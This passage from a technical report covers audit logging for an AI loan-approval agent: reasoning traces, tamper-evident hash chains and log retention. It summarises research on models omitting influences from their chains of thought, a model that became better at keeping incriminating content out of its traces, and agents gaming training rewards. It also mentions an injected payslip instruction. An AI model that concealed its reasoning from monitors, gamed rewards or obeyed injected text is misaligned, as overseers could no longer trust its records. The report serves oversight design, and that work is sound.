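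The arrangement also depends on cooperation. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it does not help if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The bank can partly protect itself against an uncooperative bureau by keeping its own record of every query and reply, with the bureau's reference number, but this would not show how the bureau arrived at its answer. If the bank needs to know that, it has to secure access to the bureau's records by contract before anything goes wrong.

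### Recording everything or taking a sample

Operators of large websites often keep only a small share of their traces, perhaps one in 100, because they mainly want to know how fast the site is and how often it fails. A sample works well for that, but is much less suitable for questions about one person. If the bank kept 1% of its traces and an applicant challenged a refusal, there would be a 99% chance that the bank had no record of it. The bank would also lose most evidence of rare faults.

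Sampling each entry separately breaks up the trees. Even if the software kept 99% of entries, only 67% of applications would have all 40 entries. Software that samples should therefore keep or drop whole traces, and every program involved has to follow the same decision. If two companies each choose 10% of traces independently, they will both have the record for only 1% of cases.

Many systems decide whether to keep a trace when it starts, before the outcome is known. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available then, including the operation, the model and its provider, but none of these shows whether an agent handling a loan application will refuse it. Other systems wait until the trace is complete and keep it if it looks important, for example because it contains an error. This works better, but someone must predict what will be important. A bank that kept every refusal and discarded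 the approvals could not check whether it treated two groups of applicants differently, because it would need both the refusals and the approvals to compare them.

Recording everything also has drawbacks. Greptime reports that earlier OpenTelemetry conventions created a separate event for every message, which filled long conversations with small entries that were hard to search and connect. The newer conventions put the conversation's history in the span or in a single event. A bank can likewise keep all the information in fewer entries.

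An agent's operator can sample measurements of speed, routine checks that a service is running, and the fragments in which a model delivers its output, provided the complete output is in the log. It should never sample:

- actions that change something outside the agent, such as payments, letters and edits to records, or the permission for them
- decisions about a person, whatever the outcome, with the data they relied on
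- blocked actions, errors and expected events that did not occur
- approvals, overrides and interruptions by people
- delegations to other agents and the creation of short-lived ones
- changes to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or limits
- the start and end of each session

For the lending agent, that covers most of the 40 events in each application. The remaining entries take up so little space that the bank has little reason to record only a sample of them. A delivery robot with six cameras is harder, because nobody can keep all its images indefinitely. Its designers can still record every decision, command and human intervention, and keep images only from the minutes around a collision, near miss or emergency stop.

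## Recording why the system acted

The bank's specification requires the lending agent to log the reasons for its decisions, which is also a requirement at level 4 of the investigators' scale in IEEE 7001. A "reason" can be a rule that applied, the data a decision depended on, the text the model wrote while working on it, or an explanation produced afterwards. Engineers capture each of these differently, and each supports different conclusions.

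### Four reasons for one refusal

Suppose an applicant with a monthly income of €2,000 asks for a loan of €4,500. The credit bureau reports that she already repays €620 a month on other loans, and the new loan would add €140. The total, €760, is 38% of her income. The bank's limit is 35%, so the agent refuses. But she had already paid off one of those loans, a car loan at €200 a month, and the bureau had not updated its report. The correct figure was 28%.

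| Kind of reason | What the log holds for this refusal | How the bank captures it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Repayments 38% of income, limit 35%, approval blocked" | The program that checks the limit writes the entry | The rule applied and gave this result on these figures |
| Data | The payslip and the bureau's report | Software saves a copy of each item the agent receives | What information the agent had and, with reruns, which items changed the outcome |
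| Reasoning trace | "Repayments too high. She also changed jobs in March, so income may be unstable." | The model's provider returns the text and the bank's software stores it | The model produced this text |
| Later explanation | "Your loan repayments would be too high for your income." | A model or an employee writes it, and the mail service keeps a copy | What the bank told the applicant |

The most reliable reason a log can record is a rule that ordinary software enforces. If a program blocks every approval above 35%, its log entry proves that the agent could not have approved this loan. If the limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, the log can show that the model received the limit but not that it applied it.

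A saved copy of the bureau's report proves that the agent's input included the car loan. To find out whether the decision depended on that loan, an investigator can rerun the application without it. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so this takes several runs. If the agent refuses in all 20 reruns with the original report and approves in 18 of 20 without the car loan, the refusal depended on that outdated entry. If it still refuses every time, something else was enough to cause the refusal, perhaps the change of job. Reruns need the same model, instructions and tools, so the bank may be unable to do them if the provider has withdrawn the model.

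The reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Here, the new job appears in the trace but not in the letter. The trace can't prove that the job affected the decision, but the investigator can vary the job in the next rerun to test whether it did.

An explanation given afterward is the weakest evidence of why a system acted. A model asked why it refused a loan writes a new text from the information it is given, which may not include what led to the refusal. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a more structured record, with separate fields for the claim, the evidence offered for it, the tests made, what is missing and the verdict. Software could then check that the evidence field points to a real document. However, the model might fill in every field correctly and still leave out something that influenced it. *TRACE* also does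 not claim to measure the quality of reasoning.

The bank can log only as much of the trace as the model's provider returns. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, whereas Anthropic has a mode that returns the raw text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can omit hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the agent first favoured approving the loan and then decided against it, a summary might contain only the refusal. The bank should therefore label each stored trace as raw or summarised.

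### Experiments on faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers cannot easily read that computation, so many of them test faithfulness by adding a known influence. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace should show that influence.

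In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out these hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so a long trace may still be incomplete.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that could be judged from the text, and a judge model found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those citing a professor's opinion,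 and 35.5% for those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before. If lending agents behave similarly, a trace is more likely to reveal the use of forbidden data than deference to an earlier decision.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, but that does not show that its traces had become more faithful since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The way acknowledgement is judged can change the score a lot. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search with a panel of three models for unclear cases gave 82.6%, and the single judge gave 69.7%. For the professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3% and the judge 53.9%. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor,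 but the judge classified only about half as relying on the opinion. One model ranked first under the second method and seventh under the judge. A supplier's claim that its traces are "90% faithful" therefore means little without an explanation of how the supplier measured it.

Young's results are also a good argument for keeping traces. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of traces and no answers. A bank that kept only the agent's letters would lose much of the evidence that something improper had influenced a decision.

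These were exam questions with artificial hints, so the bank would need to test its own agent. It could take 200 old applications, add a note that a branch manager has doubts about the applicant, and rerun them. Suppose the note turns 40 approvals into refusals, and it appears in the agent's trace for 26 of them. In the other 14 cases, an investigator who relied on the trace would miss the cause. The bank should also rerun the applications without the note to see how many decisions change by chance.

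A correct decision doesn't show that the reasoning trace is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines school mathematics, where software can check each step, and finds that models can reach the right answer through a wrong derivation even without pressure to mislead. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) studies the same problem in difficult physics questions.

### Whether a reader can use the trace

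Monitorability is separate from faithfulness. A behaviour is monitorable if someone who reads the trace or the answer can detect it better than a simple baseline would, so monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model. Li and colleagues had three language models judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The judges performed poorly even though they had all the information they needed: the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, one of the three models tested, they agreed with the human label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Across all three models tested, the judges recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

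In a second study, Li and colleagues found the reverse. A monitor reliably identified the cases in which an authority's opinion had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, and seven analyses of the model's internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the behaviour. The monitor's success therefore did not show that the traces were faithful. If the bank's auditor finds nine of ten planted errors by reading traces, the bank has evidence that this auditor can find errors of that type, but much less evidence about whether the traces match the agent's real reasons.

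Some influences are also easier to see than others. In MonitorBench, a set of tests cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, monitorability was lower when a cue mainly affected the final response than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate steps. A new debt limit that the agent must use in its calculations would probably leave clearer signs in its trace than a remark that only affects its final decision.

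### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Most current frontier models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, according to evaluations cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, but a newer model is not necessarily easier to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's earlier article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, had presented the lack of such control as reassuring for safety.

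OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. An upgrade can make traces less informative without changing the log's format, so the bank should repeat its test with planted notes whenever the model changes.

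Some safety researchers fear that OpenAI's choice of architecture will encourage other companies to go further, until models reason in ways that people cannot read at all (Fortune, 2026). This worries them more than Astra itself does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI has published data and code from its own monitorability tests, so other developers could report comparable results.

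### The dispute over logging traces

Those who want traces in the log argue that actions often don't reveal intentions. Suppose the lending agent approves a loan without a document check. The log of its actions looks the same whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or decided to skip a slow step. The trace might show which happened. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes agents that found increasingly complex ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended, and presents the reasoning text as a promising way to catch this. Gizmodo reports OpenAI's claim that reading traces has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

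Critics warn that a misleading trace can be worse than none, because it gives investigators a plausible reason to stop looking. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that organisations increasingly use traces as audit logs, and calls such audits unsound if the traces don't reflect the model's computation. In the refused application, an investigator who accepted the trace's statement about the new job might never check whether the car loan was still open.

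The critics' evidence is a strong reason not to treat traces as findings, but a much weaker reason not to store them. An investigator who follows a misleading trace loses some time and has to do a few reruns, whereas a discarded trace might have been the only sign of a cause that nobody thought to test. This argument assumes that investigators will still be able to learn something from traces, which depends partly on how developers train their models.

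### Keeping traces away from graders

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the trace and marks down bad reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking traces while the bad behaviour continues. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this happened. Developers therefore try to hide traces from graders. Anthropic (2025) stated in a December 2025 addition to the Claude Opus 4.5 documentation that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

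Companies have sometimes failed to follow this practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the traces to the grading function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, considers this a significant reason to trust the traces less. It estimates that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have revealed the error.

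OpenAI discovered similar accidents in its own training and asked Redwood Research to comment on its investigation, which found no clear loss of monitorability. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader in question had handled 1.5% of the training attempts. The reviewer largely agreed with OpenAI in Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. He still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught them to leave worrying goals out of their traces, because OpenAI's tests could have missed such a narrow effect.

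Traces may become less informative even if graders never see them. Redwood Research points out that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits, and that grading only the final answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning. The bank cannot check this from outside, but it can ask the provider whether graders saw the traces, and for what share of training, and keep the answer with the record of the model's version. If the bank trains the agent further on its own loan files, it should not reward traces for sounding careful or fair, because that could cause the same problem.

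### When explanations create too much trust

Explanations are supposed to give users confidence in a system, but no more than it deserves. Winfield and colleagues warn that the over-confidence found in the experiment they cite may add to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than is warranted. At the bank, the officers who review the agent's recommendations on larger loans are most at risk. A fluent paragraph in favour of refusal could make an officer less inclined to open the bureau's report.

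The experiment predates current agents, so the bank should measure the effect. It could give 40 officers the same 50 applications, ten of them with a planted error in the agent's recommendation. Half the officers would see the recommendation and the data, and the other half would also see the agent's explanation. If the officers who saw the explanation caught five errors on average and the others caught seven, the explanation would be weakening their review.

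A letter that says only "Your repayments would be too high" gives the applicant in the example nothing to dispute, but she would see the mistake at once if it listed the repayments the agent counted, including €200 a month for a car loan. Officers could see these figures first, and the agent's explanation only after recording their own view.

### A rule for using traces

The bank should log the trace as evidence of what the model wrote, but no requirement should rest on the trace alone. The specification must therefore require every ground in a refusal letter to point to a rule's result or a saved piece of data. An investigator may use the trace to form a theory about the cause, but must confirm the theory with a rerun or an independent record before reporting it as a finding.

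To check whether the log meets this standard, a tester can prepare 50 trial refusals, each with one planted cause, delete the reasoning traces, and give the remaining records to an investigator who doesn't know the causes. If the investigator identifies fewer than 45 of the causes, the bank needs to record more about its rules and data.

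## Making alteration of the record detectable

An investigator working out why the lending agent refused a loan has to trust that nobody has edited the records. Careful reading often misses such edits. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, changed one item in each of 115 records of coding agents' work, then asked readers which records had been altered. A panel of people identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The best of three language models identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

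A log is tamper-evident if a check can reveal later changes to it. The bank may be unable to stop someone from changing an entry, but it can make the change detectable.

### Who might alter the log

| Who | Possible motive | Defence | What the defence does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lending agent | It makes a mistake, or follows an instruction hidden in a forged payslip | A separate program writes the entries and holds the keys | Actions that never reach that program |
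| An intruder who takes over the server | To hide the break-in | Hashes and copies that left the server before the break-in | Entries written after the break-in |
| The operator, meaning the bank or its staff | To avoid blame for an unlawful refusal | Hashes that outsiders hold | Entries that were false or missing from the start |

Because the bank also controls the separate program, only someone outside the bank can provide evidence against its own administrators.

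### A recorder outside the agent

The recorder should run on a different machine from the agent. The agent needs permission to send it information, but not to edit or delete anything.

The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, as websites do with requests from ChatGPT agent. If the agent held the private key, an instruction hidden in a payslip could lead it to sign a false entry, and the signature would still be valid. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, therefore has the log's operator sign the entries. Sharif's draft uses the agent's own key in its signing procedure, but its section on independent recorders recommends that they sign with a separate key. The bank should have the recorder sign with a separate key.

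Few agents come with such a recorder. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the program that runs the agent kept the record. Three kept a log that this program could only add to, and the other 13 had nothing an outsider could check. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

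### Hashes and the chain

A hash function turns any input, from one word to a scanned payslip, into a short code of fixed length called a hash. The fingerprints in Sharif's format are hashes. The most common function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

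Storing a hash beside each entry isn't enough, because whoever changes the entry can compute a new hash for it. A hash chain makes each hash depend on everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins the two items end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, builds its log with the same formula.

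The table shows four entries for application 48213, in which the payslip reader misread €2,400 as €3,400. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. Someone changes the income in entry 2 to €2,400 to hide the error.

| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application for €4,000 received | 5be0 | 5be0 |
| 2 | Payslip read, income €3,400 | 91c7 | d23a |
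| 3 | Loan approved | 0f48 | 77e1 |
| 4 | €4,000 paid out | c6a9 | 1b5d |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets d23a for entry 2 but finds 91c7 in the log, and so knows that something has changed. If the culprit replaces 91c7 with d23a, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because its hash depends on the one before it. The culprit then has to replace the hashes of entries 3 and 4 as well. Once that is done, the whole chain is consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of c6a9 can tell that it was altered.

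The programs that write and check the chain must put each entry into exactly the same form before hashing it, since even an extra space would change the hash. Sharif's draft requires a published set of rules for this.

### When the operator rewrites the whole chain

An operator with the complete log can recompute every hash in it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured about 48 microseconds to record one chained entry. At that speed, the bank could rewrite a day's 80,000 entries in about four seconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permissions and log on a separate machine, acknowledges that only a reference held elsewhere can reveal a complete rewrite.

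Signatures help detect changes made by an intruder who does not have the recorder's private key. But if the bank controls that key, it can rewrite entries and sign the new versions, so the signatures won't reveal the change.

The bank can make changes to its own past entries detectable by sending checkpoints to an outside witness. A checkpoint is the latest hash in the chain, with its entry number and the time. Suppose the bank's external auditor receives c6a9 just after the payment. If the bank later rewrites entry 2, the chain ends in 1b5d, which doesn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor stores only a few dozen bytes and learns nothing about the applicant.

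A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so the bank could still rewrite anything logged since the last one. If the bank sent a checkpoint every 100 entries, it would have at most a little under two minutes to rewrite a new entry in the lending agent's log, compared with up to a full day if it sent one each night.

The witness could also be a public log or a time-stamping authority, which signs the hash with the date and time. According to *Mandato*, seals and timestamps from a qualified provider carry a presumption of integrity under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Anyone who disputes the sealed checkpoint would then have to show that it is unreliable.

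Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. This lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed on a witness beforehand. They estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events for a checkpoint every 100 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, based on measurements on a test network and assumed fees. The lending agent's checkpoints would cost about $1.84 a day on that network, or around $5,500 a day on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have chosen an auditor in advance. The bank already knows its auditor and its supervisory authority, so such a service would probably be simpler for it.

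An operator can also keep two versions of a log and show one to the auditor and another to a court, and each version would pass every internal check. To detect this, the witnesses have to compare the checkpoints they received, or the operator has to publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how well each layer of protection detects alterations by making each kind of change at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events.

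| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The trees detected these changes by storing a hash for each batch of 100 events. None of the checks raised a false alarm. The results mostly confirm that the mathematics works as designed. The 100% in the third column assumes that the attacker cannot also replace the stored batch hashes.

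### Merkle trees and short proofs

A chain is awkward when a court wants to check only one entry. To connect entry 2 to the day's final hash, the bank would have to hand over every later entry, most of them about other applicants.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries, the recorder first computes their hashes, a, b, c and d. It then computes p = H(a || b) and q = H(c || d), and finally the root, H(p || q), which it puts in the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank gives the court entry 2 and the hashes a and q. The court computes b from the entry, p from a and b, and the root from p and q. If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 2 was in the log in exactly that form when the witness received the root.

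This proof, called an inclusion proof, took two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Seventeen hashes are enough for 131,072 entries, so a proof for one of the lending agent's 80,000 entries needs at most 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. The saving grows with the size of the log. Crosby and Wallach compared the two methods in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was there, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

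Their tree can also show that a newer version of a log contains all of an older one. Suppose the auditor has Monday's root and Tuesday's root. The bank sends a pruned version of the tree, with just enough hashes to compute both roots. If both match the auditor's copies, Tuesday's log includes all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same positions. An operator who had gone back to Monday morning and recorded a different history from there could not produce this proof.

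Somebody has to ask for these proofs because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. They also note that an operator who knows which entries will not be audited can alter them without being caught. The bank's contract with its auditor should therefore set a minimum number of checks and let the auditor choose which entries to check.

### Sequence numbers and closing entries

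*aiAuthZ* numbers every log entry, so if a log contains entries 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 is missing. It includes the number in the hash, so nobody can renumber the remaining entries unnoticed. Its checking program reports whether it found a gap in the numbers, a wrong link to the previous entry or a change in the entry itself, which helps an investigator work out what happened.

Someone can cut off the end of a log without leaving a gap in the numbering. If the last five of an application's 40 entries disappear, the remaining 35 look complete. Sharif's format therefore ends each session with a closing entry that holds the number of entries and a hash computed from all the links in the session. A session without a closing entry has either crashed or lost its end.

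However, Sharif's format starts a new chain for each session. If the lending agent opens one session per application, someone could delete the whole record of application 48213 without breaking any other chain. The draft recommends, but does not require, storing each session's final hash in a separate system that accepts only additions, which would reveal the deletion. The bank can also number the sessions and link each day's closing hash to the previous day's. Bindschaedler and colleagues link their batches in a similar way, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible break.

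The recorder assigns all these numbers, and it can number only what it receives. If the agent makes a payment by a route that avoids the recorder, the numbering continues without a gap. The payment gateway's own transaction numbers are better evidence of a missing payment. If the log contains payments 501, 502 and 504, the bank knows to ask about 503. The bank could also have the gateway refuse any payment that arrives without a signed receipt from the recorder.

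### From time-stamping to Certificate Transparency

None of this cryptography is new. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping. In 1999 Schneier and Kelsey published a method for protecting logs on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The method makes any change to entries written before the attack detectable, but it can't guarantee that later entries are true. The newer systems for agents have the same limit.

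Crosby and Wallach instead assumed that the computer keeping the log is untrustworthy from the start. Their design is better suited to disputes with an operator, since a bank that wants to hide a discriminatory refusal can tamper with its own log without a break-in.

The largest use of these methods is Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. A company that issues certificates might give one to an impostor by mistake. Certificate Transparency records issued certificates in public Merkle logs, as Nordberg explained in *Auditable logs?* (2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the approach to agents' actions, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

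The comparison with agents is limited because a website's owner can search the public logs for certificates they never requested, but an applicant cannot search the bank's confidential log for decisions about her. Even if she could, she would not know how many entries to expect. Publishing the roots lets outsiders detect changes to the log, but someone with access still has to check the entries against what happened.

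### The Agent Audit Trail draft and adopted work

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is the most complete of the proposed log formats for agents discussed here. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, requires a hash chain and makes signatures and outside timestamps optional. It also recommends keeping one copy of the log in a searchable database for everyday use and a second, append-only copy that belongs to someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor. A program should compare the two copies hourly or daily.

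The draft is still one person's proposal and expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. Its claims about the law need checking. It lists August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, although the EU had postponed them a month earlier. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on life cycle processes. It also attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12, whereas Help Net Security attributes it to Articles 19 and 26. A provider could still use the format, but shouldn't rely on the draft's compliance tables.

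In September 2026 an IETF working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) as its own draft, under the name AI Identity Management System. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, quotes the draft's rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change a great deal before it becomes a standard, if it ever does. Even then, the rule would bind only those who choose to follow the standard.

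Zhao also notices that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log limited to those fields could prove that the entry for a €4,000 payment was unaltered, but it would not show whose account received the money.

### What the protection costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 20 microseconds to record an event in a plain log and 48 microseconds with all their protections. Each entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes. With the protections, the lending agent would spend about two milliseconds per application on recording and store 41 megabytes a day. About one entry in a hundred completed a batch and took 30 milliseconds, because the program had to prepare the checkpoint. The tests used mostly artificial events on a single computer, but the protections added even less time in a small trial with 38 events from real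 coding agents.

Sharif estimates that each entry takes about two milliseconds, nearly all of it for the signature, but doesn't describe the tests in detail. At that rate, the agent's 40 entries would take about 80 milliseconds. An outside timestamp takes between 50 and 200 milliseconds, so the draft recommends requesting one per batch of entries rather than one per entry.

Tamper-evident logging is also practical on small devices, which matters for robots. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle tree program for connected devices that processes more than 130,000 entries a second and needs less than five megabytes of memory for 100,000 entries.

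### What an intact log cannot prove

Cryptography can show that an entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true. In the four-entry example, entry 2 was wrong when it was first written, and a perfect chain would have preserved the mistake.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can pass its check even if the record was false when it was written. They added a hash chain to the record of a coding agent called aider and made the software that runs the agent leave one of the model's replies out of the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

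Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records looked complete. Dai and colleagues discovered the omissions only because they kept a second record, outside the program, of everything that passed between it and the model. In that set of runs, comparing the two records also exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records.

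Zhao proves that no amount of sealing can replace such a second record. The proof compares two versions of the same day. In one, the lending agent sends 2,000 letters and logs them all. In the other, it also sends one letter that it does not log. The log, hashes, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases. Any check that uses only the log must therefore give the same result in both, so it can never establish that the log is complete. A record from the mail service would show the extra letter. The proof assumes that the mail service keeps accurate records and that the people who run the agent cannot change them. The second assumption may fail if the same bank administrators control both systems.

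Specialised hardware could narrow the gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway was an unmodified version that records every call it handles. They have not built this, and it would still not record actions that bypass the gateway.

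A hash also can't bring back deleted data, so the bank can still delete personal data if it keeps them outside the chained entries.

### Whether Article 12 implies tamper-evidence

Article 12 does not explicitly require tamper-evidence, but some makers of log-signing tools argue that it implies this requirement. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a discussion site run by the European Commission, argues that the Act in effect demands records that a stranger can verify without trusting the operator. The post describes its writer's own verification tool and does not represent the Commission's view. The Help Net Security article argues that any system with outside keys, a receipt for every action and a verifiable chain meets the aim of Article 12.

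Their best argument is that authorities consult logs when they doubt the operator's account, and a log that the operator could have rewritten gives them little reason to stop doubting it. But Article 12 also names monitoring by the provider and the deployer as a purpose of logging, and a bank that wants to know whether its agent is refusing too many people has no motive to alter the log. The legislators also listed specific contents for the logs of biometric systems, so they could have added a rule against tampering if they had wanted one. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who have built a system with cryptographic protection, accept that the Article does not prescribe it.

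The claim that Article 12 already requires tamper-evidence is therefore weak, though a harmonised standard could still make tamper-evidence part of the accepted way to comply. The vendors' practical advice to protect the record is much better, because protection adds a few milliseconds per application, and without it the bank may be unable to defend a lawful decision.

The bank can add this protection to its specification as a requirement with a test. A tester with full administrator rights makes 50 altered copies of a day's log. The tester changes one entry in 20 of them, deletes one entry in another 20, and removes an entire application from the last 10. After each alteration, the tester recomputes the chain and signs it again. An outside auditor, who has only the checkpoints, receives these copies mixed with 50 unaltered ones. The log passes if the auditor identifies all 50 altered copies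 and accepts all the others.

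## Keeping the log, protecting privacy and granting access

Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help an applicant whose records the bank has already deleted. But the log holds payslips, debts and other people's names, and the longer the bank keeps these records, the more personal data it has to protect. The bank therefore has to decide how long to keep each part and who may read it.

### The six-month minimum

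Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it.

The rule has limits and exceptions:

- It covers only the logs under a company's control. If the lending agent's log exists only on the bank's servers, the software firm that sold the agent has nothing to keep.
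- Other EU or national law can provide otherwise. Both articles specifically mention data protection law.
- Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives this rule for providers and Cyberday's *Article 26.6* for deployers. The bank therefore has to check the retention periods in that law too, whereas a software firm usually does not.

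### How long a harm can stay hidden

It is better to base the retention period on how long a harm can go undiscovered. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in January, when the credit bureau still lists the car loan she has repaid. The bureau corrects its report in March. In October she applies for a mortgage elsewhere, learns about the old mistake and challenges the January refusal.

If the bank deletes its logs after six months, it deleted hers in July. It may still have a copy of its letter, but it can't show which repayments the agent counted, and the bureau's current report no longer contains the mistake, so neither side can establish what went wrong.

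The bank needs to keep the log long enough for someone to discover the harm, complain and have the complaint investigated. If discovering the harm and complaining take nine months and the investigation takes three, that means keeping it for at least a year. The bank can estimate the period for other applicants from past complaints. If 99% arrived within 33 months of the decision, keeping logs for 36 months would leave at least three months to investigate nearly all complaints.

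Such figures include only people who noticed that something was wrong, and an applicant who suffers discrimination can't see how the agent treated others. CEN's draft rule, which ties retention to when irreversible harm can be identified, suits this problem better than a fixed period, but it gives the bank no date to enter in its deletion software. Approved loans can also cause harm that takes years to appear. A borrower who could never afford a five-year loan may not miss a payment until the fourth year.

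When someone complains, the bank should keep the logs for that application until the dispute ends. If the cause may be a fault in the payslip reader, the bank should also keep the logs for other applications that used the same version of the reader. The bank can delete much of the rest sooner. According to VDE, the draft ISO/IEC standard reserves long-term storage, with secure backups, for logs that regulation or law requires.

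### What storage costs

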